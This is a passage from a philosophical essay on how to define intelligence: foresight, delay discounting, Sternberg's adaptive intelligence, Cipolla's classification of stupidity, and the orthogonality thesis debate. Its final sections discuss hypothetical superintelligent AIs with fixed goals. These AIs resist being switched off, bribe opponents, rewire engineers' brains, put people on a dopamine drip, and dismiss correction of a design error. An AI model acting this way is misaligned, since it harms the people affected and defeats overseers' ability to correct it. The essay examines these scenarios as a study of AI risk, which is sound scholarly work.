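Dewey also objects to a kind of narrowness that the argument from regret cannot cover. Someone who has thought of only one outcome can go straight ahead, and sometimes this works. But when unexpected difficulties arise, he has fewer resources than someone who chose the same course after considering others. A stamp collector who has only ever thought of buying at auction is stuck when auction prices double, while one who also knows the dealers and other collectors can carry on. This criticism applies to how the collector thinks about means, not to his single-minded love of stamps, so Yudkowsky's paperclip maker could accept it without making fewer paperclips.

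Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* explains how foresight develops. People first throw and shoot more or less by instinct. After seeing what happens, they think of throwing in terms of its outcome and take aim. They come to see past effects as possible consequences of future acts. Like Hobbes, Dewey therefore makes foresight depend on memory, so even a very capable agent may foresee little in a situation unlike any it has met before.

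### One step back

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster compares human choice with natural selection to show exactly what an agent without foresight fails to do. He describes selection, in a deliberately simplified form, as a machine that receives small random mutations, accepts those that increase the reproductive capacity of the organism carrying them, and rejects the rest. Eventually the machine may reach a state in which every available mutation would be harmful. It then stops at what Elster calls a local maximum, like a climber in fog who keeps going uphill and halts on the first hilltop.

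An example with four positions in a row illustrates the problem. An agent starts at A, can move one position at a time, and receives the value of its current position each round.

| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per round | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A process that accepts only immediate improvements moves from A, which earns 3 per round, to B, which earns 5. It then stays at B for ever, because C earns only 4. An agent that can look two steps ahead accepts the drop to C in order to reach D, which earns 9. In its first round after leaving B, the agent earns 4 while the process earns 5. After two rounds the agent leads by 13 to 10, and after ten by 85 to 50.

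Elster calls this an indirect strategy, which means accepting something unfavourable now to gain something very favourable later. His simplest example is investment. Learning to touch-type is another example, since beginners are faster at first if they look at the keys, and many never put up with the slow weeks of practice.

Elster pairs indirect strategies with waiting, the ability to refuse a favourable option in order to accept a better one later. Suppose an agent at A could move either to B or straight to the better option, D, but could never get from B to D. If the chance to move to B comes first, a process that takes every improvement accepts it and loses D for good. An agent that can wait stays at A until the way to D opens. Elster considers the patent system a form of waiting, because it slows the spread of each invention but leads to more inventions.

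The idea goes back to Leibniz, who held that human beings could step back to jump further. Elster quotes his comparison of appetite with a falling stone, which takes the straightest path towards the centre of the earth and breaks on a rock. It would have got closer if it had had the mind and the means to turn aside. Leibniz concluded that appetite leads us only to pleasure, while reason and will lead us to happiness.

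People do get stuck at B. Elster claims only that humans have a general ability to reach the highest position, so their failures need a special explanation, whereas with natural selection the successes need one. Natural selection can succeed when a changing environment carries a population across a dip. If C became worth 6 for a while, the process at B would move to C and then to D, and it would stay at D after C fell back to 4. An observer who saw only where it ended up might credit the process with foresight.

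Human foresight itself, on Elster's account, is ultimately a product of natural selection. A process that can't look ahead has made creatures that can.

An agent may foresee that D is better and still stay at B because, as with the loan, it doesn't care enough about later rounds. Suppose an agent sees all four positions but multiplies the value of each reward by 0.1 for every round of delay. Staying at B is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.05 and so on, or about 5.6, while going to D by way of C is worth 4 + 0.9 + 0.09 and so on, or about 5, so the agent stays at B. Moving to C loses 1 unit now and gains 4 units in every later round, which is worthwhile only for an agent whose discount factor is above 0.2.

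### The digger wasp

The usual example of skill without foresight is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female stings a cricket to paralyse it without killing it, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. She then pulls the cricket in, lays her eggs next to it, seals the burrow and leaves for good. The grubs later feed on fresh cricket. This looks like careful planning, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the usual story, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless competence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to express the worry that humans might be the same on a larger scale.

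The story is oversimplified. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced it through an engineer's popular book on the brain, published in 1963, to experiments the French naturalist Henri Fabre did in the 1870s. Fabre did report a wasp that repeated the inspection forty times, and the others he tested in her colony were equally stubborn. But in another colony, after two or three trials, one wasp took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it directly into the burrow, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, in a different place, he found stubborn wasps again. The 1963 book seems to have drawn on a paragraph in an encyclopaedic work of 1931. The same paragraph reports that an American *Sphex* gave up the inspection after several trials, but the retelling left this out.

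Keijzer adds that there are sometimes practical reasons for a repeated inspection, and that many other findings show digger wasps to be adaptable. So the forty inspections illustrate what skill without foresight would look like, but they are a poor guide to wasps in general. The wasps that caught on don't prove that wasps have foresight either, because they may have learned from two or three failures without picturing any consequence in advance.

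In her undisturbed routine, the wasp stores a cricket as food for offspring she will never meet. Natural selection can produce such behaviour whether or not she has any idea what the cricket is for, so behaviour that serves a distant future is weak evidence of foresight. An agent gives better evidence if it changes what it does when someone alters its circumstances. Fabre's experiment tested for this, though the results were mixed.

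### What foresight adds to prediction

Someone who judges intelligence by means-end skill could accept nearly everything so far. Bostrom's definition of intelligence already includes prediction and planning. The shifty debtor and the sly salesman do badly by their own goals because they fail to look ahead, and we can criticize them for that without a separate standard. If foresight is only the ability to predict, it is part of means-end skill.

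Defenders of the foresight view must therefore say that a foreseen future has to affect the choice. Dewey makes this point when he says that we anticipate results as people "concerned in the outcome" and not as mere onlookers. Prediction is possible without such concern. *Thinking Ahead* (2025), by Gong, Fan and colleagues, presents questions for AI models that interpret driving videos, and describes "foresight intelligence" as having separate parts, including simulating possible futures and evaluating them against a goal. One question asks what would most likely happen if the car turned left over the next three seconds. A model can correctly answer that there would be a collision without any stake in avoiding it.

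A defender of this view has to say how much weight the future should get. If any weight at all is enough, the student passes easily, since her fourth payment still counted as 1.23 units when she signed. An agent with a discount factor of 0.01 also passes, though hardly anyone would call it far-sighted. If the future must weigh as much as the present, which is Plato's standard, hardly any human passes. A defender who sets a minimum weight has moved from criticising the student's foresight to telling her what to care about, and he needs an argument about goals to support that.

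The remaining possibility is that the future should weigh as much as the agent itself cares about it. This makes foresight almost a part of means-end skill again. The difference shows in a shopper who knows exactly when her credit card bill is due and badly wants to be able to pay it, but doesn't think of the bill at the till. She cares about the consequence and could have predicted it, but she doesn't use that ability. Whether means-end skill covers this failure depends on whether we judge a skill by what a person can do or by what she usually does. Defenders of foresight judge it by what she usually does.

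Caring and predicting also affect one another. Hobbes compared thoughts to scouts and spies that find the way to what we desire, and inferred that a man without strong desires can't have much judgement. Dewey similarly held that an outcome's importance motivates us to observe. An agent indifferent to next year has little reason to find out what will happen then, so it will often predict badly as well. But this is only a tendency, because someone could pay the indifferent agent to make forecasts, much as the alien paid for paperclips.

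### Patience and test scores

Whether far-sighted people also score higher on intelligence tests is a factual question. Psychologists have studied it mostly through delay discounting, the tendency to prefer smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart* gives the example of choosing between $1,000 now and $4,000 in ten years. Someone with a yearly discount factor of about 0.87, the same factor at which the loan broke even, values the two equally. With a factor of 0.8, the $4,000 is worth about $430 today, so the person takes the $1,000. With 0.95, it is worth about $2,400, so the person waits.

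Participants in such a task know what they will get and when, so they have to predict little. The task mainly measures how much weight they give to a known future, which is what the foresight view adds.

Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined the results of 24 earlier studies. More intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less, with an average correlation of about −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The relation is real but weak. If both traits are roughly normally distributed, the person with the higher intelligence score in a randomly chosen pair will be the more patient one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

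To find out why patience is related to intelligence at all, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues, in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, measured discounting, general intelligence and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) in 103 healthy adults. People with better working memory were more patient, but working memory did not predict patience beyond what intelligence scores already predicted. Keeping a distant reward in mind beside a present one may take mental capacity, but a correlational study can't settle that. Later research on university students found the same relation between patience and intelligence with several measures of discounting, but only modest links between discounting and gambling or substance use.

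Choosing the sooner reward is not always short-sighted. A person who owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent interest, and has no other way to repay it, is better off taking $1,000 now than $4,000 in ten years, because by then she would owe about $6,200. Other people may choose the sooner reward because they doubt that the later one will arrive. Some of the choices counted as impatience in these tasks are therefore sensible responses to debt or broken promises, and part of the correlation between patience and intelligence may reflect differences in income and upbringing.

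Research on children supports this suspicion. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one treat immediately or get two by waiting, and early follow-ups found that children who waited longer did considerably better in adolescence. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) repeated the comparison with a larger and more varied sample, concentrating on children whose mothers had no college degree. Waiting at about age four still predicted achievement at fifteen, but the correlation was half as large as in the original work. Controlling for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment reduced it by a further two thirds.

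In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave 360 adults a set of decision tasks that tested, for example, whether people keep putting money into a failing investment because of what they have already spent, and whether they can judge how much they know. Participants also reported which of a long list of misfortunes they had suffered, from bad sunburn to a night in jail. Each misfortune was counted only for people who had had the opportunity to suffer it, so people who had never had a mortgage got no credit for not defaulting on one. This partly answers the earlier worry about the surgeon who takes the hardest cases.

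People who did better on the decision tasks reported better outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.29, and some relation remained after controlling for cognitive ability and social background. So the tasks measure something that ordinary ability tests miss. However, the misfortunes were self-reported, and few of the tasks measure foresight directly. At most, the study shows that good judgement in a broad sense goes with fewer misfortunes.

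In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests measure how well people reason once someone has set them a clear problem, while rationality also requires them to notice when reasoning is needed. He illustrates this with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most can work through both possibilities when told to, but few do so unprompted.

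Stanovich argues that "intelligence" should refer only to what intelligence tests measure, which excludes this habit of thinking things through. If the word covers good judgement too, people will assume that anyone with a high test score has good judgement, and schools and employers will go on selecting for the score. The narrow meaning also makes it unsurprising that clever people do foolish things, since someone like the sly salesman can be both intelligent and irrational.

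The strength of this argument depends partly on how closely the two traits are related, and later evidence suggests a closer relation than Stanovich's earlier work implied. *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), by Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, presented a full test of rational thinking, and total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. On the same assumption as before, whichever of two people does better on one test will also do better on the other about three times in four. Defenders of the foresight view can reply that traits so closely related may reasonably share a name. But the rationality test also covers skills other than foresight, such as probability and scientific reasoning, and the correlation between patience and cognitive ability is nearer to 0.25 than to 0.7. A high score on an intelligence test is therefore poor evidence that a person will give much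 weight to the years ahead.

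## The view that long-run results decide

The psychologist Robert Sternberg doubts that a high test score shows intelligence at all. His definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, let individuals choose their own goals. In more recent work, he asks whether behaviour helps people and their species to survive. This is close to the view that an agent is as intelligent as its choices turn out to be in the long run.

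By this standard, every borrower who makes all five payments on the loan does equally badly, whatever he foresaw. Foresight matters only because it usually improves results. The nurse does as badly as the shopkeeper, although she was merely unlucky.

### Adaptation and test scores

Sternberg describes the puzzle behind his theory in *The Emerging Role of Intelligence in the World of the Future* (2018). IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet problems such as air pollution, climate change and antibiotic resistance remain, and some are getting worse. He suggests that schools now reward memory and analysis so heavily that they crowd out the creative and practical skills needed to solve such problems.

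Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, begins from the fact that nearly all definitions of intelligence mention adapting to one's surroundings. He takes "adapting" in its biological sense, so adaptive intelligence is intelligence people use to help their species, or their own line of descent, survive and thrive. He reserves "general intelligence" for what intelligence tests measure, including vocabulary, memory, inductive reasoning and spatial visualization.

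Survival alone would be a strange measure of intelligence, because cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years. Sternberg therefore distinguishes narrow adaptation, changing oneself to fit the environment, from broad adaptation, which also includes changing the environment to fit oneself and finding a new one. Cockroaches are good at changing to fit their environment but poor at changing it or finding a new one. He also stresses that the skills needed to adapt vary by place. Yup'ik children in Alaska can drive a dog sled across scores of miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, and he thinks most of their teachers would die trying.

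He objects to test scores partly because psychologists often check a new intelligence test by comparing it with older ones, which shows only that the tests measure related things. They also check scores against school grades and success at work, but these are what Western societies happen to value, and height also correlates with success without being a kind of intelligence. He also asks why continuing a series of numbers should be better evidence of intelligence than thinking of ways to prevent a disaster.

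These are good arguments against assuming that the tests measure intelligence, but they don't show that survival is the right standard. For that, Sternberg relies on the claim that intelligence is adaptive by definition, and most of the definitions he has in mind describe an *ability* to adapt. A strong swimmer who chooses to stay in a sinking car has the ability to save himself but doesn't use it. Sternberg considers the reply that people damage their environment because of greed or short-term thinking, not a lack of intelligence. He accepts that this may be largely correct about general intelligence, but answers that adaptive intelligence, by definition, requires behaviour that leads to survival.

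Sternberg responds in the same way to the suggestion that intelligent life tends to destroy itself, which some writers have offered to explain why no aliens have visited us. He objects that a set of skills that proved fatal would not deserve the name "intelligence". If we accepted this, we would only need another word for the skills that build rockets. Whether species with those skills tend to wipe themselves out is a factual question that a definition can't answer.

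The standard is also hard to apply to humans. Over the century in which IQ scores rose, the human population roughly quadrupled and people came to live much longer, so judged by survival so far, humans have done extremely well. Sternberg's verdict that they are behaving maladaptively is mostly a forecast of what climate change, weapons and resistant bacteria will do. The forecast may be right, but then he is judging people by consequences they can foresee rather than by results so far.

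He comes close to accepting this himself. He allows that a society's belief that burning coal is good for humanity could be called adaptively intelligent, and he says the same of accepting the best science of the time, even if it later proves false. He blames people today because they could easily find the facts if they looked. The shopkeeper who didn't turn the page faces the same criticism, which depends on what people could have known, whatever the eventual result.

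The theory is easier to defend as advice. In *History of the Theory of Adaptive Intelligence*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Sternberg (2021) wants society to focus on adaptive intelligence instead of general intelligence, or at least alongside it. He also treats the theory in the book as prescriptive, meaning it recommends how people should think and act. A school could follow the recommendation without deciding what "intelligence" means.

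### Education and trained stupidity

Glinsky and Sievert (2023), in *A new economic and financial theory of money*, define intelligence as understanding the long-term consequences of short-term actions. They add that an intelligent agent takes the path that leads to the outcome it wants, even when another path is easier. Glinsky (2024), in *The inherent goodness of well educated intelligence*, contrasts such an agent with "trained stupidity", which reacts as it was trained to and optimizes the short term, for example by maximizing visits to a website whatever the effects. He describes education as learning to think critically and studying the outcomes of many past actions. He says that anyone who compared the treatment of Germany after the two world wars would always choose something like the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that followed the second.

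Glinsky does argue for part of this. In a closed economy, one member's costs are another's revenue, and a member's suppliers eventually become its customers. Suppose a baker and a brewer each spend 10 units a week, and buy only from each other. If the baker cuts his spending to 5, the brewer earns only 5 and can spend only 5 on bread. The baker saves 5 units once, but his weekly sales fall to 5 and stay there.

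The argument works only if the money comes back to whoever paid it. A baker who sells mostly to passing travellers can underpay the brewer for years without suffering for it. Glinsky nevertheless claims that in such a system everyone wins or everyone loses in the end. His premise doesn't establish that, because a thief's gain also exactly equals his victim's loss, and the thief may stay rich for the rest of his life.

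He also has a mathematical point about impatience. He writes the value that an agent maximizes as

*V* = ∫ e^(−*νt*) *R*(*t*) d*t*,

where *R*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and the integral adds up the rewards over time. He calls *ν* "viscosity", by analogy with friction in a fluid. Each period of delay multiplies a reward by e^(−*ν*), so this is the discount factor in another form. The loan's factor of 0.95 corresponds to a viscosity of about 0.05, and 0.8 to about 0.22. Raising *ν* can make an agent choose a smaller total, as it does with the loan. Whether that is stupid depends on whether the plain total is the right thing to maximize, and Glinsky assumes that it is. He uses "viscosity" for debt, slavery and intolerance as well, which nothing in the equation supports.

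Glinsky also merely asserts the claim in his title. He says that intelligent beings know the wider consequences of their actions and strive to make them good. But striving for good consequences is a goal, and Bostrom's definition allows an agent to know the consequences without having that goal. Glinsky also blames viscosity for harmful advice from ChatGPT and expects AI built without viscosity to be empathetic, but he describes no experiment that compares AI with and without it.

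### What competition favours

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, tries to draw a conclusion about goals from long-run results. Its author grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but he denies that we should expect a mind that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay devoted to such a goal. He argues that competition in complex surroundings systematically favors agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, keep their options open and improve their understanding of the world.

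His reason is that keeping a petty goal burdens an agent. "Paperclip" is a human category for bits of bent wire, so as the agent's understanding of physics improves, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly.

Even a small disadvantage could matter. Suppose a paperclip maker's resources grow by 9 per cent a round and its rival's by 10 per cent. If they start equal, the rival has about 2.5 times as much after 100 rounds and nearly 100 times as much after 500.

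The author regards human beings as weak evidence for his view. Evolution gave them drives that helped them survive in small bands, but they now use contraception, build monasteries and map the radiation left over from the early universe. Their old goals grew more abstract as they learned more. He admits that they also kept many of the old ones, and one species can't show where minds in general would end up.

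He says the strongest objection to his view is that an agent with a petty goal could win early and then prevent anyone from competing. In the example, a paperclip maker that started with twice its rival's resources would stay ahead for about 75 rounds, which might be long enough to eliminate the rival. He replies that a ruler without rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. This shows that the ruler would have to stay capable, but not that it would stop wanting paperclips, because a paperclip maker also has good reason to stay capable.

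One commenter questioned whether competition favours intelligence. The commenter argued that ants are very successful because they fit their particular surroundings, and that simple agents that copy themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete very clever ones. Someone replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is probably true of ants and people, but bacteria have adapted to antibiotics fast enough to worry Sternberg.

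Other readers made a more basic objection: the essay is about which agents survive, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could build. One of them said that competition of course makes some goals more common than others, and that people who accept the thesis don't have to deny this. The essay has a partial answer, because it attacks an expectation about real systems and concedes the point about possible ones. But the objection is decisive against using survival to measure intelligence. Suppose two investors are equally good, but one spends a tenth of her profits on stamps while the other reinvests everything. The stamp collector will end up with less money even though she is no worse at investing.

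The author lists findings that would count against his view, including narrow agents regularly beating intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments. We would learn more from such a finding about what helps agents compete, but we couldn't conclude whether the winners were more intelligent unless we had already decided to call winners intelligent.

### Where the long run ends

Anyone who judges by results has to decide when to stop counting them. Suppose a town builds a dam, and we record the gains and losses in twenty-year periods.

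| Period | What happens | Gain or loss | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The town pays for the dam | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | Cheap power brings in trade | +10 | +6 |
| 3 | Silt ruins the fishing downstream | −9 | −3 |
| 4 | The silt turns into good farmland | +8 | +5 |
| 5 | The dam bursts | −12 | −7 |

An observer will call the dam a good plan after the second or fourth period and a bad one after the first, third or fifth. A sixth period could reverse the verdict again. If the builders' intelligence depends on the total, it changes long after they are dead, even though their reasoning was the same throughout.

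Markun (1927), in *How to Conquer Stupidity*, quotes George Dorsey's remark that he can test a person's intelligence only as he can pick the winner of a horse race: "I know at the end of the race." Unlike the result of a race, however, a reputation can keep changing. Markun suggests that if the American states were still British colonies, people who remembered Nathan Hale at all, whom the British hanged during the American Revolution, would probably think him a fool. John Brown's raid against slavery had almost no chance of success, but its failure helped to bring about abolition. Markun asks whether Brown would have been more of a fool if slavery had lasted. He prefers to disregard later judgments of such people and ask what they were trying to do.

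Defenders of the view can reply that many effects fade. If a plan brings +8, then −4, +2, −1 and so on, halving each time, the total settles at about 5.3 and never falls below 4, so the plan still counts as good however long we wait. Legg and Hutter get something similar in their formula by allowing no negative rewards and capping the total at 1. The objection therefore applies only to plans whose later effects stay large, but these include the cases that interest Sternberg most, such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

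Discounting could also shrink late effects. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the dam's total is −1 after the fifth period, and later gains of up to 12 units a period could never make it positive. But with a factor of 0.8 per period, the verdict still reverses every time, as it does with no discount. The defender has to choose a factor, and the disagreement over the student's loan was about that choice.

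Others might judge results at a natural endpoint. For prudence, that could be death, since a person's own good presumably ends there, but the dam's builders also cared about their town. For a species, it could be extinction, which is at least final. But most species that have ever lived are already extinct, and ours presumably will be too at some point. If extinction proves a lack of intelligence, every species will eventually count as unintelligent. If what matters is how long a species lasts, cockroaches again rank far above us, and only Sternberg's requirement of broad adaptation keeps them from counting as more intelligent.

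### Whose gains and losses

The total also depends on whom we include. Sternberg imagines a well-paid manager whose job involves polluting the ocean, and complains that the manager would count as intelligent by the usual criteria. If the manager gains 6 units, his neighbours lose 2 and later generations lose 9, the total is +6 for the manager alone, +4 when we include his neighbours and −5 when we also include later generations.

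In *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, the economic historian Carlo Cipolla sorts actions by their results for the person who acts and for others. Publishers Weekly describes the short treatise as tongue-in-cheek, but its classification is clear enough to use.

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| The person acting gains | Intelligent | Bandit |
| The person acting loses | Helpless | Stupid |

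Someone who harms others and gains nothing also counts as stupid. People are seldom consistent, so Cipolla classifies each person by a weighted average of their actions. This is a sensible way to move from judging plans to judging an agent.

By these definitions, a borrower who ends at −5 while the lender makes a profit is helpless, not stupid. The polluting manager is a bandit. Cipolla says bandits who gain more than others lose have "overtones of intelligence", and those who gain less have overtones of stupidity. The manager, who gains 6, belongs to the first group if we count only living people, who lose 2, and to the second if we also count later generations, which brings the loss to 11.

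Cipolla recognizes that we must also choose whose values to use. He measures a robber's gains by the robber's values and the victim's losses by the victim's. By this rule, the engineer who sets out to ruin herself is a bandit, because she gains what she wants most while her grieving relatives lose. By her relatives' values she loses as well, which makes her stupid. More detail about her finances won't settle which classification is right.

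Sternberg thinks his argument holds whether we count the survival of the species or of a person's own genes. That may be true for a threat to all human life, but the two often diverge. A childless doctor who dies fighting an epidemic helps the species survive without passing on her own genes. Sternberg also dismisses individual adaptation as biologically meaningless and says that evolutionary biologists scarcely consider individuals. But biologists often measure the fitness of individual animals by counting their surviving offspring.

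Sternberg's better reason for looking beyond the individual is that nobody can weigh one life against millions without making a moral judgement. Critics can object that preferring the species is a moral judgement too. Sternberg answers that choosing number puzzles as the test of intelligence also reflects someone's values. That may be so, but it means that his standard depends on values just as the one he rejects does.

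Judging by the fate of the species also makes it hard to compare people. If humanity dies out, the manager and the scientist who tried to stop him belong to the same extinct species. To rank the scientist higher, we have to look at what each contributed. If her warnings changed nothing, the results give us no reason to prefer her, and we would have to credit her for what she understood or was trying to do.

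## The view that intelligence must also judge its goals

Crediting the scientist for what she was trying to do requires judging her goal as well as her skill. Some people think we should judge every agent this way. They fault the stamp collector for never asking in thirty years whether stamps were worth collecting, even if he wants nothing else and dies without regret.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

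In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12–13), Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotēs*) as the ability to work out how to reach whatever target one has set, and then reach it. He praises cleverness when the target is noble and calls it mere cunning when the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target, so he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

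Suppose one treasurer spends ten years stealing from his charity, while another spends ten years keeping hers solvent. Both forecast cash flows, prepare for auditors' questions and adjust their plans when something goes wrong. They may be equally clever, but only the honest treasurer can have practical wisdom.

Aristotle only partly supports the idea that people find good goals by reasoning. He says that virtue makes the target right while practical wisdom finds what leads to it, and he thinks people acquire virtue of character mainly through habit. If so, the embezzler's main fault is in what he learned to want. But Aristotle also says that vice distorts our view of the starting points of action, which suggests that the embezzler has made a mistake. Scholars still disagree about how much Aristotle thinks the intellect contributes to good goals.

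We could conclude that the embezzler lacks part of intelligence, or that he is fully intelligent but lacks wisdom. Aristotle's text allows either conclusion, because none of his terms matches "intelligence" exactly. Terence Irwin's 1985 translation used "intelligence" for *phronesis*, which most translators call "practical wisdom" or "prudence".

### Reflecting on a goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to saying that an agent unable to judge its goals lacks part of intelligence. They examine a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they reconstruct as follows.

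- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but about different kinds of intelligence. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. Bostrom, whom they quote, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis concerns what they call instrumental intelligence, another name for means-end skill. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

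Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone whose parents raised him to count grains of sand could come to doubt that this was a good way to live. A mind that far exceeds ours in every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about means-end skill, the claim about control becomes doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but endangers nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.

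Müller and Cannon call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its "frame". A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI playing Go that could widen its frame enough to think of bribery would not also wonder whether some things matter more than winning.

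The general is a weaker example than she seems, because she gives up the battle to win the war and so changes only an instrumental goal. The same is true of an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon need a general who asks whether the war is worth winning. Even that general might ask this only because she cares about something else, such as her soldiers' lives.

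In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that means-end skill is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips and considers four ways it might fail to replace this goal with a better one. Müller and Cannon had listed all four and found them implausible, since humans sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones.

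- The AI might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever humans can.
- It might be able to reflect on them but never do so. He thinks it would very probably reflect on its instrumental goals. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It might reflect on its final goal but almost never change it. Häggström defends this possibility.
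- It might change its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this because an AI's goal, as he uses the word, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

His defence is that an agent needs a criterion to compare two goals. While the AI is deliberating, its goal is still paperclips, so it will judge each choice by how many paperclips it produces. Suppose that keeping the goal would produce 1,000 tonnes of paperclips and save no forests, while switching to conservation would produce 10 tonnes and save fifty forests. The AI will keep its goal, because only an agent that already cared about forests would count them. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, makes the same point about a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason to keep it.

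Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

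Häggström also addresses why some thoughts would be out of reach for a Go-playing AI. The AI could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, but it should accept the claim only if it is true. If "utility" means games won, and killing everyone doesn't affect the games, then killing everyone has zero utility. Accepting the claim would then be an error, like concluding that the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes errors less likely. Häggström suggests that humans are more flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what they want.

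The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that an agent that switched for this reason had never had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. This answer is too easy, because we could say that an agent had always wanted whatever it ended up pursuing. The means-end view faced the same difficulty when we inferred the shopkeeper's goals from whatever he did.

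Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity" because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. They might not be if objective moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them and, once it knows them, must act on them. He calls this combination of claims the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and argues only that AI remains a risk as long as the combination might be false.

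Dung cites a survey of philosophers that gives some idea of how many would accept the combination. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share smaller.

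He also argues that internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence behave well. Internalism is a view about when someone counts as sincerely judging an act to be wrong. Suppose an AI writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the scenario is just as possible.

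Häggström successfully rebuts the charge that the argument about AI has to change the meaning of "intelligence". If stable final goals are possible, an agent can take a very wide view, reason about ethics as well as anyone, and still want only paperclips. His claim that all intelligence is means-end skill is less convincing. He supports it by saying he can't easily think of an aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, but an ability that serves goals might also be useful for judging them.

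His defence also works best for an agent with a single clear goal, and he says it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all. Someone who wants both wealth and friends can't decide how much each matters by asking which choice brings more wealth. People have to weigh goals like these all the time, and Häggström's reply is compatible with counting that weighing as part of human intelligence.

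### Understanding an instruction

Some critics think a very capable machine with a foolish goal must have misunderstood something. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers train an AI to value smiling human faces, and when it becomes powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes Bill Hibbard's 2006 objection that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

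Loosemore makes the same complaint about an AI nanny that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. He thinks the example works only if the nanny treats its own conclusions as infallible, so that it answers "I don't care" when its engineers explain that the drip plan comes from a design error.

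Yet such an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its information may be out of date, and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore thinks the machine would contradict itself if it knew all this and still refused to reconsider. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account, as human minds do.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand an intention without adopting it. Yudkowsky denies that an AI contains a separate, sensible agent that reads the code and decides whether to follow it. He adds that if engineers told an AI to maximize their satisfaction with its code, it might do that best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before rewiring them. He is right about an AI that has such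 a rule, but Yudkowsky worries that engineers may write a different rule from the one they intended.

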